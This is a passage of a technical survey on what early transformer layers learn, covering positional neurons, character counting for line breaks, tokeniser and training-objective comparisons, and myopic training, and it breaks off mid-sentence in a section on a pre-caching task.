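Voita and colleagues looked for individual neurons that depend on position. They ran 2,048-token passages of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code through OPT models, and compared how often each neuron fired at position $t$, written $f_t$, with how often it fired overall, $f$. The mutual information between position and firing is

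$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

where $T$ is the length of the passage. A neuron that fires equally often everywhere scores 0. With natural logarithms, one that always fires in the first half and never in the second scores 0.69. The researchers counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05. This is a lenient threshold, because a neuron that fired on 66% of tokens in the first half and 34% in the second would just pass, even though its firing still depended mostly on the text.

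The clearest examples are neurons that behave far more regularly, switching on and off repeatedly as the position increases. The strongest of these fire only in certain ranges of positions, whatever the text. The second layer of the 125M model has ten such neurons. Their ranges have similar shapes but are shifted relative to each other, so together they cover all positions and none is redundant.

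These oscillating neurons are the most common positional type in models smaller than 6.7B, but the larger models have none. Between 13B and 66B, neurons that are always on in one range of positions and always off in another are also replaced by neurons that do only one of the two. Voita and colleagues suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position.

The oscillating neurons evidently develop during training. In 125M models trained on a smaller dataset, they were absent after 50,000 and 150,000 batches and present after 300,000, although other strong positional neurons were already present by 50,000. A model trained for 300,000 batches without position encodings also had strong positional neurons but no oscillating ones. The mask may explain this difference, because a neuron needs only a threshold on $1/t$ to fire before a certain position, but to switch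 on and off repeatedly it must also distinguish later positions, where $1/t$ hardly changes.

### Why a model would track absolute position

Absolute position is usually little help in predicting the next token. Training passages often start at arbitrary points in a document, so the 700th token has no typical successor. Short stories of similar length are one exception, because position gives some idea of how close the ending is.

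Position is more obviously useful for finding other tokens. A head has to find the previous token to join "Libert" to "arian" or to record which token came before, which an induction head uses. In a model with absolute positions, the head can find the previous token by comparing two position vectors. The benefit depends on what the head retrieves, which may improve the next prediction or one much later in the text.

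In OPT, positional neurons are common in the first third of the network, become rarer, and then return in a weaker form. Voita and colleagues similarly suggest that the early ones help detect short patterns and the later ones help with longer contexts.

This is still a hypothesis. First-layer heads read the position vectors before any neuron has processed them, so positional neurons can help only heads in later layers. The researchers didn't remove the neurons to see whether those heads then attended to the wrong tokens. The largest OPT models have no oscillating neurons, yet they presumably find neighbouring tokens at least as well as the small ones, so oscillating neurons can't be essential for this.

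### Counting characters to the end of a line

Position within a line can matter much more for the next token. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the correct next token is a line break.

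Suppose every line has 12 tokens followed by a line break. A model that uses only the frequency of line breaks gives each one a probability of 1/13, for a loss of 3.7 bits. It also loses 0.12 bits at each of the other 12 tokens because it assigns some probability to a line break there. A model that predicted exactly where each line ends would avoid both losses, which total about 5 bits per line. Real lines vary in length because words don't divide evenly into the line width, so the model has to count characters and take the next word into account.

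Gurnee and colleagues found ten features in layers 1 and 2 (counting from zero) that respond to the number of characters since the last line break. One fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. Because the features overlap, their relative strengths give a finer estimate of the count than any single feature. Together they trace a curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions of the residual stream.

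The character count starts with the embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. Several heads in layer 0 attend to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line and after that spread their attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the line break indicates how many tokens have passed, much as with the marker in the $1/t$ example. Each head in effect multiplies the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters and corrects for longer or shorter tokens. The heads begin spreading their attention at different points in the line, so the sum of their outputs is more accurate than any single head's estimate. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. Probes after layer 1 are still typically off by about five characters, and later layers improve the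 estimate.

The count is useful only together with the line width, which the model represents at the line-break tokens. Other heads compare the two and attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full. Much later in the network, features combine the remaining space with the length of the expected next word and raise the probability of a line break if the word won't fit.

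Interventions confirm that the model uses the count. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the count's dimensions from an early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt changed whether the model predicted a line break. The evidence on OPT's positional neurons does not show such specific damage.

### What training rewards in each case

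The count of characters in the current line helps predict the next token, so the direct training signal rewards it. But the model needs several more layers to turn the count into a line break, so this isn't one of the predictions that need the least computation. The count is better described as preparation for later layers at the same position. Tokenisation makes counting harder because the model isn't given the number of characters in each token, but a model that read single characters would also have to track its position in the line.

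The line width is a better candidate for a feature that later positions shaped. The model computes it at a line break, and heads at later tokens use it to predict the next break. The heads that compute it are partly different from those that count characters elsewhere, so it isn't simply a by-product of that counting. But the width may also help the model predict the word right after the break. If a line ended eight characters short of the limit, that word should have at least eight characters, or it would have fitted. Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond to this unused space. They studied only a finished model, so they couldn't determine whether this immediate benefit would have been enough to produce the width features.

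If training builds these features because they help predict line breaks, a model that saw little text with fixed line widths should have weaker ones. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and tested whether open models predicted the line breaks. GPT-2 models were right 12 to 20% of the time, compared with 64% for Pythia 410M, which is much smaller than the largest GPT-2. A linear probe also recovered the count less accurately from GPT-2, with a best $R^2$ of 0.36, compared with 0.72 for Pythia 410M.

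T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data. But GPT-2 was also the only family in the comparison with learned absolute positions, and position encoding could affect how easily attention heads count back to a line break. Training the same architecture with and without fixed-width text would separate the two explanations. The count was easiest to recover at layers 3 to 6 in most of the open models, and in none of them was it easiest to recover in the first two layers, so its very early appearance in Claude 3.5 Haiku may not be typical.

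## What changes when the tokeniser changes

A model that read single letters could count characters more easily, but it would have to assemble every word, including common ones that a subword tokeniser keeps whole. Changing the tokeniser is therefore the most direct test of the repair account. Researchers can make the tokens smaller, down to bytes (an English letter takes one byte, a Chinese character usually three), or larger, so that "New York" becomes one token.

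| Units | Early layers repair splits | Early layers learn the cheapest predictions | Early layers prepare for later computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | Almost every word needs assembling, over more layers | Features for short byte sequences, such as "q" then "u" | Representations of words and names, available later |
| Subwords | Only split words need assembling | Features for short token sequences | Representations of words and names within a few layers |
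| Longer than a word | Little assembly remains | Features for short sequences of the longer units | Representations of names, available sooner |

Byte-level models make it hard to tell whether early layers assemble words or learn the statistics of neighbouring units, because a neuron that fires on "Libertaria" both helps to assemble the word and predicts the final "n". Longer units make the two easier to distinguish. If a tokeniser keeps words and common phrases whole, early layers have little left to assemble, but the statistics of neighbouring units are still useful for prediction.

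No study seems to have trained otherwise identical models with different tokenisers and compared their early neurons. In the nearest equivalent, Feucht and colleagues searched Llama 2 and Llama 3 for sequences that each model treats as units. They found a much smaller share of split words and names in Llama 3. This fits the repair account, because Llama 3's larger vocabulary splits fewer words. But the models differ in more than their tokenisers, and the method missed nearly all the split words.

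### How bytes redistribute the loss

Losses per token are not comparable between tokenisers, because one model may predict in two steps what another predicts in eleven. Total losses are comparable, since the probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its bytes $b_1, \dots, b_m$:

$$-\log_2 p(\text{word}) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} -\log_2 p(b_k \mid \text{earlier text},\, b_1, \dots, b_{k-1})$$

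Researchers divide the total by the number of bytes in the text and report the result as bits per byte.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained transformers on bytes and on subwords. In their billion-parameter byte model, 57% of bytes had a loss below 0.1 bits and 7% had a loss above 4 bits. When each token's loss in the subword model was divided evenly among its bytes, the figures were 16% and 2%. Averaging the byte model's losses over the same subword tokens removed most of the difference, so the choice of units mainly affects where the difficult predictions fall.

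In a byte-level model, the hard predictions fall mostly at the beginnings of words. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of answering "Who composed the Magic Flute?", where the "M" of "Mozart" is much harder to predict than the letters after it. If early layers learn whatever takes the least computation, they should learn to predict those later letters. At the space after a word, however, the model has to predict the first letter of the next word, which often depends on the whole word it has just read. The direct training signal therefore rewards assembling words in a byte model too.

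### Inside a byte model

Wang and colleagues tested where their byte model gathers information about words by having it copy strings of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position while copying several consecutive letters. This resembles how information about a split word collects at its last token, but the test used only ten strings.

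They then tested whether some layers could work without separate bytes. A smaller byte model divided the text into spans of about four bytes on average, starting a new span wherever a byte was hard to predict. Over a chosen range of layers, the researchers replaced the vectors $h_i$ in each span $P_j$ with their average, ran the layers on the averages, and added the resulting changes to the original vectors:

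$$z_j = \frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{i \in P_j} h_i, \qquad \hat{h}_i = h_i + \Delta_{j(i)}$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is what the chosen layers add to the average $z_j$, and $j(i)$ is the last span that has ended by position $i$. The model received no further training.

When layers 21 to 27 of the 28 ran on averages, benchmark scores stayed close to normal. Starting the averaging earlier lowered scores much more, and they clearly recovered only when it started at about layer 17 or later. The layers before that may still be assembling words, which would take many more layers than the few Llama 2 needs. They may also use individual letters for something else. The averaging never began before layer 5, so the experiment can't show whether some words are complete by then.

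Averaging four tokens at a time damaged the subword model almost wherever it was applied. Wang and colleagues conclude that only the byte model tolerates averaging. But four subword tokens cover around 16 bytes, or roughly three words, so the subword model lost far more detail. A fairer comparison would average 16 bytes at a time in the byte model.

The byte model also added vectors for byte n-grams to its embeddings, and most of its layers included a convolution over 16 neighbouring positions, compared with 4 in the subword model. The n-gram vectors and the wider convolution could both do some of the work of combining short sequences of bytes that the early layers would otherwise do.

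### Designs with a separate encoder

Running every layer at every byte takes a lot of compute. At equal training compute, Wang and colleagues always got a lower loss from subwords than from bytes. Other designs therefore use a small encoder to combine bytes into groups and a much larger network that runs once per group. A small decoder then turns the output back into bytes.

In the Byte Latent Transformer, a separate byte model divides the text into groups of bytes, starting a new group where its uncertainty about the next byte is high. The encoder has one layer in the standard design and three when groups average eight bytes. It also receives vectors from a table for sequences of three to eight bytes. Pagnoni and colleagues varied the table and the encoder's depth while keeping the total number of encoder and decoder layers at ten.

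| Table of byte sequences | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 9 | 0.850 |
| No | 5 | 5 | 0.843 |
| Yes | 5 | 5 | 0.844 |
| Yes | 3 | 7 | 0.824 |
| Yes | 1 | 9 | 0.822 |

One encoder layer was enough when the model had the table, but without the table five layers did slightly better than one. This could be because the table stores short sequences, which leaves the encoder less to assemble. That explanation is hard to reconcile with another result, that the table made no difference when the encoder had five layers. Each layer removed from the encoder was also added to the decoder, so some of the gain may come from the deeper decoder. Measurements of loss also don't show where the assembly happens, and the large network may finish whatever the encoder leaves undone.

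Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, let training determine the boundaries. Their model, H-Net, has a four-layer encoder, which compares its output $x_t$ at each byte with the output at the previous byte:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \cos\big(W_q x_t,\; W_k x_{t-1}\big)\Big)$$

A new group starts wherever $p_t$ is at least 0.5. Training adjusts the matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ along with the rest of the model. In the published examples, most boundaries fall at spaces, and when the researchers removed the spaces, the model often still separated the words.

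Words therefore seem to be useful units even when no tokeniser imposes them. But an extra term in the loss also pushed the average group length towards six bytes, the average when text is cut at every space. The groups ended up shorter, averaging 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6 bytes of a GPT-2 token.

Learned boundaries may also fall at spaces because this helps the model predict the first letter of the next word, which is usually the hardest. *SOMBRERO* (2026) points out that when a group starts at a space, the large network does extra computation that helps predict that letter. Boundaries at spaces could therefore lower the loss even if treating words as units of meaning didn't help the model. At equal compute, H-Net reached 0.755 bits per byte both with learned boundaries and with a fixed rule of cutting at spaces. An ordinary transformer with GPT-2's tokeniser reached 0.756.

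Trained subword models can also be converted to use bytes. Pagnoni and colleagues used the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as the large network and trained it further with a new encoder and decoder. The converted model scored 63.7 on MMLU, compared with 66.3 for the original and 25.2 for a byte model trained from scratch with the same compute. *Bolmo* (2025), from the research institute AI2, describes converted models with one and seven billion parameters that match or surpass leading subword models of similar size.

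Much of what a subword model has learned evidently remains useful when its input units change. But these comparisons measured benchmark scores, and the converted Llama model kept its original early layers, so they don't show whether the encoder made those layers redundant. Researchers could test this by removing the first few layers and checking whether the model does worse than when other layers are removed.

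### Multi-word tokens

Ordinary subword tokenisers don't merge across spaces. *SuperBPE* (2025) keeps this restriction for the first 180,000 vocabulary entries and drops it for the remaining 20,000, so common sequences of words can become single tokens. The paper compares two models with eight billion parameters, the same vocabulary size and the same training compute. The one with multi-word tokens did better on 25 of 30 benchmarks and needed 27% less compute to run. Its early layers may have had fewer tokens to combine into phrases. But longer tokens also let a model read more text for the same compute, and benchmark scores can't separate these effects.

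Multi-word tokens also change what the model has to predict. If "New York" is one token, the model no longer has to combine two tokens into a name or predict "York" after "New". Early features for the pair should then disappear, whether they combined the tokens or predicted the second one.

Changing only the input avoids this problem. In *Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025), the embedding at each position is a sum of vectors for the last token, the last two tokens and so on:

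$$e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n} E_k\big(t_{i-k+1}, \dots, t_i\big)$$

*Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025) similarly gives frequent n-grams their own input vectors and leaves the output vocabulary unchanged. At "York", such a model receives a vector for the whole name, but at "New" it still has to predict "York". If early features only combine tokens that the tokeniser split, those for "New York" should weaken. A feature at "New" that raises the probability of "York" should remain. The papers mainly report overall performance, which improved steadily in *Over-Tokenized Transformer* as the table of input vectors grew. They don't establish which early features remained.

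### Adding words to a trained model

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) expanded the vocabularies of trained models for languages that tokenisers split into many tokens. The tokeniser of their main model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses almost ten times as many tokens for a text in Odia as for the same text in English, although the number of characters is similar.

To choose new tokens, they used the method of Kaplan and colleagues, which checks whether a model can write out a word from a single internal vector. They also applied it to parts of words. The tokeniser splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", and the model could write out "Lay" from the first layer's vector at "ay" and "Layla" from the fifth layer's vector at "la". In several languages, the beginnings of words tended to become recoverable at earlier layers than the whole words. This result measures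 early layers directly and agrees with the patching results from Llama 2, in which information about longer words passed from piece to piece.

The researchers then turned the recovered vectors into embeddings for the new tokens and trained only those embeddings. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, scores were about 20 points higher than with simpler ways of creating them. For languages in Latin script, averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces worked best. Recovered vectors also gave poor results in languages the model doesn't officially support, perhaps because it was trained on too little text to learn their words.

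Some new tokens made the splits worse. For example, if "elop" becomes a token, the tokeniser applies it before its ordinary merges, so "development" changes from "deve", "lop" and "ment" to "de", "v", "elop" and "ment". Leaving out new tokens shorter than three characters raised reading-comprehension scores by up to 15 points and hardly changed the number of tokens. The early layers may have been unable to reassemble some words from their unfamiliar splits.

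Mehta and colleagues measured the expanded models' token counts, loss and benchmark scores. All the layers stayed frozen, so neurons that assemble words could not have weakened even if the new tokens had made them unnecessary. The models also continued to write many words with the old tokens. In most of the languages tested, token counts fell by less than half as much as the new vocabulary allowed.

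### Names and fixed expressions

Early layers also combine whole words, as the Pythia neurons for "social security" and the Vicuna results for "Diana, Princess of Wales" showed. Separating these words is not a tokenisation error, so early layers can't have developed such features merely to correct bad splits.

Defenders of the repair account can reply that spaces are an arbitrary boundary. The network has to store the meaning of "social security" just as it has to store the meaning of a split word such as "patrolling". SuperBPE shows that a tokeniser could treat a phrase like "social security" as one token. On this view, detokenisation means combining any tokens that together have a meaning of their own.

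That is a reasonable description of what the layers do, but it weakens the claim that the tokeniser is the cause. SuperBPE adds at most 20,000 multi-word tokens, far fewer than the number of names and expressions in a large body of text, so a model would have to combine words under any practical tokeniser. The tokeniser would affect which combinations the model has to learn and how many steps they take.

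Learned boundaries can also put more than one word in a group. A version of H-Net with two successive encoders sometimes groups "such as" together, but also "the backbone", which is not a fixed expression. It reached 0.743 bits per byte, a lower loss than the version that mostly separates words, although it also has an additional encoder and decoder. The Byte Latent Transformer puts the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" in one group and the rest of the name in another, because everything after "Ge" is easy to predict.

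Phrase neurons could develop for the same reason. A neuron that responds to "social security" might raise the probability of "number" as well as represent the phrase's meaning. The search in Llama 3 also found sequences such as "are brownish", which have no special meaning as a unit. If "detokenisation" included these, it would mean little more than detecting n-grams, and the repair account would no longer lead to distinct predictions.

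## What changes when the training objective changes

A model trained to fill in hidden words uses the same kind of tokeniser as GPT-2, but it never has to predict what comes after the last word it has read. If early layers combine tokens because the tokeniser splits words, this model's early layers should combine them too. The model should lack features that exist only to predict the next token.

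| Objective | Tokens that each position can use | What the loss requires at that position |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Itself and earlier tokens | The next token |
| Masked-token prediction | The whole text, with some tokens hidden or replaced | The original token, at a small share of positions |
| Translation (encoder) | The whole source sentence | Nothing directly |
| Masked diffusion | The whole text, with a varying share of tokens hidden | The original token, at hidden positions |

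A translation model has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that attends to the encoder's output while it writes the translation.

### One architecture, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared the first three objectives. They trained six-layer transformers on the same English text, with the same starting weights and vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. For translation, they analysed only the encoder. The findings held when they repeated the experiments with other random starting weights, different amounts of data and a second language pair.

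In masked training, the model had to recover the original tokens at a selected 15% of positions. Of the tokens at these positions, 80% were replaced with a mask marker, 10% were replaced with a random token, and 10% were left unchanged. When a selected position showed an ordinary token instead of the marker, that token was therefore correct only about half the time.

To find out how much each layer's vectors reveal about the input token, the researchers estimated mutual information. This is hard to calculate for continuous vectors with 512 dimensions, so they collected five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted the vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters. They could then treat the cluster as a label and calculate

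$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

where $T$ is the token and $C$ is the cluster. Suppose that the only tokens are "is" and "was", and that they are equally common. If each cluster contains only one of them, the cluster identifies the token and the mutual information is 1 bit. If each cluster is three-quarters one token and one-quarter the other, it is only 0.19 bits.

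Under next-token training, the mutual information between a layer's representations and the input token fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top, while information about the next token increased. The translation encoder also lost information about the input token, but much less. Under masked training, information about the input token fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues describe this as two stages, in which the model first gathers context and then reconstructs the token.

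The researchers explain the recovery by noting that although later layers can't restore information that a whole layer has lost, a single position can regain it from other positions that may still hold relevant information. Alternatively, the token's identity may never have left the position. Clusters reflect the largest differences between vectors, so the identity could have remained in directions where the vectors differ too little to affect the clusters. A second test gave almost the same curves, but it has a similar weakness because it checked whether the vectors closest to each other belonged to the same word.

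### What differs in the first layers

In the first layers, the training objectives differ most clearly in how much rare tokens influence other positions. The researchers measured a token's influence by stopping all other positions from attending to it in one layer and recording how much the vectors at those positions changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the next-token model, but they were not the most influential tokens in the lower layers of the masked model.

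This difference seems to come from the damaged input rather than from what the model has to predict. When Voita and colleagues retrained the translation and next-token models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. A model that often sees wrong tokens presumably learns not to rely on an unusual one before checking its context. The same researchers had earlier found a head in the first layer of translation encoders that tends to attend to the rarest token in the sentence. They now suspect this head results from overfitting.

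The models also differed in how they used neighbouring tokens. In the masked model, the neighbours' identities became more important up to the second layer and less important after that. In the next-token model, the previous token became less important with depth as information about the next one formed. Information about position faded gradually in both models but was still noticeable in the last layer of the translation encoder, perhaps because a translation depends on the order of the source words.

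The masked model's early layers also lose some of the current token's identity, even though the model isn't trained to predict the next token. The same loss in GPT-2 or Llama could just as well result from adding context to the vector, so it doesn't by itself show that the early layers are predicting the next token.

The study did not look at individual neurons or test split words separately. Its network has only six layers, so the second layer is already a third of the way through, and the results there don't transfer directly to the second layer of a 32-layer model.

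### Split words in a translation encoder

Direct evidence that a model can combine split words without next-token training comes from Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*. They trained translation models on text split by byte pair encoding, but changed how the attention heads turn scores into weights. The usual softmax gives every token at least a little weight. Their function can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero:

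$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_j = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_j - \tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $z_j$ is the score for token $j$, and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights add up to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the function becomes softmax, and higher values of $\alpha$ set more weights to zero. Each head learned its own $\alpha$ between 1 and 2.

One head in the encoder's first layer learned a value of 1.91. At most tokens it attends only to the current one. When the current token is part of a split or hyphenated word, the head often spreads its attention over two or three neighbouring pieces of that word. Unlike the GPT-2 heads that match "Peter" with "Jackson", it doesn't connect most whole words to other words.

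For each split or hyphenated word, Correia and colleagues found the piece that gave the most attention to the word's other pieces, and scored heads by that total. The two best heads scored 88.5% and 89.8% in the model with learned $\alpha$, and 83.3% and 85.6% in the model with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.5. No head in the ordinary softmax model scored above 80%. The specialisation may therefore depend partly on the unusual attention function, though ordinary heads could do the same work less cleanly. The researchers didn't remove the head or test whether later layers received a usable representation of the word.

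The result still counts against the view that early layers combine tokens only to predict the next one. The decoder predicts the next token of the translation, but the encoder never predicts any part of its English input. No encoder position has its own loss, so every gradient that reaches the first layer comes from the decoder, through the encoder's later layers. A head that combines split words can therefore develop entirely because later computation uses its output.

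This shows that such heads can develop without an immediate benefit to the next prediction. It doesn't settle why similar heads develop in Llama 2, where recovering "advanced" also improves that prediction.

### Phrases and neighbouring words in masked models

BERT, a masked model that Google released in 2018, provides weaker evidence. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, took 3,000 phrases labelled by grammatical type, such as the verb phrase "to demonstrate", and 500 word sequences that weren't phrases. They represented each one by the vectors of its first and last tokens and the product and difference of those vectors. They grouped these representations into ten clusters and scored how well the clusters matched the grammatical labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

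The match between the clusters and the phrase types was 0.38 in the first of BERT's 12 layers, 0.30 in the fourth and 0.19 in the last, so lower layers separate types of phrase better than higher ones. But a phrase that begins with "to" is often a verb phrase, and one that begins with "the" is usually a noun phrase. The clusters could reflect these first words even if no layer combines the words of a phrase. Jawahar and colleagues didn't run the clustering on an untrained BERT, which would show how much the words alone contribute.

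The probes read a special token at the start of each sentence. One probe recovered sentence length from the first layer with 93.9% accuracy, but it reached 91.9% in an untrained model. Another probe, for altered word order, performed at chance in the first layer and reached 87% in the ninth. The first layer can give the special token only a mixture of raw embeddings, which contains little information about which words were adjacent.

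Even if masked models do combine words early, this wouldn't rule out the account based on easy predictions, because simple statistics also help to fill in a hidden token. Suppose that the token before the gap is $a$ and the one after it is $c$. If these two neighbours are independent once the hidden token $b$ is known, then

$$p(b \mid a, c) \;\propto\; \frac{p(b \mid a)\; p(b \mid c)}{p(b)}$$

A masked language model can score a missing word by adding the scores from two tables of word pairs, one for each side of the gap, and subtracting the word's overall frequency. "San" before the gap makes "Francisco" likely, as in GPT-2. But the masked position must get "San" through attention, while GPT-2 already has it at the position that makes the prediction. The same statistics might therefore produce different early features. The translation encoder is a cleaner test because none of its positions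 has to predict a missing word.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models extend masked training to writing whole texts. They learn to recover text with anywhere from a few to nearly all of its tokens hidden, and they write by starting with hidden tokens and filling them in over many steps. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small diffusion and next-token models with the same architecture, data and GPT-2 tokeniser, changing only the objective and the attention mask. The models had one to three attention layers and no MLPs, so the study could show what early heads learn but not what early neurons learn.

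The diffusion models developed two kinds of head in the first layer, one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the next. Second-layer heads use both to find an earlier or later copy of the surrounding text and fill in the missing token. As in next-token models, one layer was not enough to do this. In the two-layer models the researchers examined in detail, a repetition in random text increased the log-probability of the correct token by 3.5 to 3.9 nats. Removing either the main previous-token head or the main next-token head reduced that increase by 1.6 to 2.5 nats.

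Previous-token heads don't require next-token prediction, but their function differs slightly in a diffusion model. An ordinary induction head uses the current token to search for a match. In a diffusion model, every masked position has the same mask embedding, so the later head can't use it to find a match. The first layer therefore has to record the neighbours of the masked position as well as those of the matching position.

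Access to both sides also explains why the diffusion model did better. With four visible neighbours on each side of the gap, it scored 4.39 nats, compared with 3.46 for the next-token model. With only the four on the left, the diffusion model's score fell to 2.23.

The first layer of the diffusion models also contained a feature for the share of the text that is masked, which has no obvious counterpart in GPT-2. If a head attends equally to $n$ tokens and $m$ of them are mask markers, its output contains the marker's vector with strength $m/n$. A linear probe recovered this share from a single position with an $R^2$ of 0.82 to 0.91. As with position, an untrained head could carry some of this information. But when Catruna and Radoi copied the feature from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, the model's prediction became less certain. On average, the copy produced about 40% of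 the full difference between the two texts, while a random change of equal size had little effect.

Larger models offer less controlled comparisons. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) examined three models: LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained from scratch; Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary next-token model; and Dream 7B, a diffusion model that started from Qwen's trained weights. In layers 1 to 13 of LLaDA's 32, the vectors entering and leaving each layer had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Qwen had no such stretch.

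With six layers skipped, mostly in the first half of the network, LLaDA also kept 94% of its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while Qwen kept 6%. Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion training makes many early layers redundant. They had no next-token model that differed from LLaDA only in its training objective, so differences in training data or design could also contribute to the gap.

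A layer can also make important changes to the stream while the similarity stays at 0.95. For example, it could add a vector that is at right angles to the stream and a third as long. Llama 2 recovers split words from a much weaker signal than that, so LLaDA's early layers could be combining words without changing the stream's overall direction much.

Dream closely resembled Qwen in both its early and later layers, despite its diffusion training. Early-layer features may therefore persist after the objective that produced them changes.

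In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same two diffusion models. Replacing an early layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation sometimes lowered the loss, particularly when only a few features were active. This effect was much weaker or absent in next-token models. Perhaps the autoencoder leaves out material in the diffusion models' early layers that interferes with prediction, but the researchers did not test this. Neither study of large diffusion models measured whether the early layers combine the pieces of split words.

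### The causal mask and the shift to the next token

Next-token training differs from masked and diffusion training in two ways. The causal mask hides all later tokens, and the model is trained at each position to predict the next token instead of the one at that position. Under all three objectives, the model trains on text in which the tokeniser has split some words and neighbouring tokens help to identify each other, so any of them could produce features for combining tokens.

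The causal mask affects where a model can combine tokens. GPT-2 can combine all the pieces of a split word only at the last piece, whereas in the translation encoder any piece can attend to the others. The mask also prevents heads in next-token models from attending to the next token.

Predicting the next token instead of the one at the current position should matter more for what a layer does with the current token. GPT-2's first layer rotates the residual stream towards next-token predictions, which would serve no purpose in a masked model. Many of OPT's token detectors suppress the token they detect, whereas a masked model usually has to restore that token by the last layer.

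Comparisons of training objectives so far change the attention mask and the prediction target together, so they can't show how much each contributes. Researchers could separate the two by training a model with a causal mask to recover hidden tokens at their own positions. If its first layer still rotated towards the following token, the shift in the target could not be the cause.

### Predicting several tokens at once

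Another way to change the target is to have the model predict the next $K$ tokens from each position:

$$L_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(t_{i+k} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

With $K = 2$, the model at "Libert" has to predict both "arian" and "candidate". If early layers learn the easiest predictions, they should develop features for tokens that tend to occur two places after a given token, as well as for adjacent pairs. The model would still need to reassemble "Libertarian", because the tokeniser hasn't changed. No one seems to have published a study of early features in models trained this way.

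The closest evidence comes from *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026), which compares Llama 3.2 1B with a version trained further with next-token losses at shallow layers. At each layer of both models, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the next three tokens. The extra losses improved these predictions at the intermediate layers in every case except the third token on a programming test, where the two models stayed within one percentage point of each other.

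Ordinary training therefore seems to leave this model's early layers with less information about upcoming tokens in readable form than they could hold. This is some evidence against the idea that early layers mainly predict the next token, because if they did, adding a loss that rewards those predictions should have changed little. But the original model might contain the same information in a form that a linear map can't extract, and the additional training could have improved the layers in other ways.

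## What changes when later predictions cannot train earlier positions

In myopic training, later positions can still use a feature computed at an earlier position, such as one for "Libertarian", but their losses cannot train it. Myopic training is therefore the most direct test of whether such a feature exists because later positions use it.

### Where training stops the gradient

Positions exchange information only through attention, so that is where Wu and colleagues stop the gradient. Under myopic training, a head's output at position $i$ is

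$$\mathrm{head}(i) = a_{ii}\,x_i W + \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,\mathrm{sg}(x_j)\,W$$

The operation "sg" leaves a vector unchanged but treats it as a constant in the gradient calculation. The head also computes its attention weight for each earlier position from these constant copies.

The matrix $W$ is applied after the stop-gradient, so the loss at position $i$ still trains it. For example, a head at "arian" can learn to attend to "Libert" and copy useful information from it, but the loss at "arian" can't change the vector at "Libert" to make this easier.

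Weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic in this sense if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

The last argument is the weights at the current position, which makes the prediction, and the others are the weights at earlier positions, which stay fixed. No other weights at the current position could then improve the predictions, given what the earlier positions have computed. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with those terms blocked finds such weights, but the proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which real transformers don't have.

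The paper calls the difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model the myopia gap. A small gap shows that a model can do well without pre-caching, but an ordinary model might still do a lot of it. The paper therefore also measures how much accuracy an ordinary model gives up on current predictions to improve later ones. It trains a second model purely for immediate predictions, using vectors from the frozen ordinary model at earlier positions. If the ordinary model does make this tradeoff, the second model should be clearly better at predicting the next token.

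### A task that rewards advance work

To check that pre-caching can happen at all, Wu and colleagues built a task that is very hard without it. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

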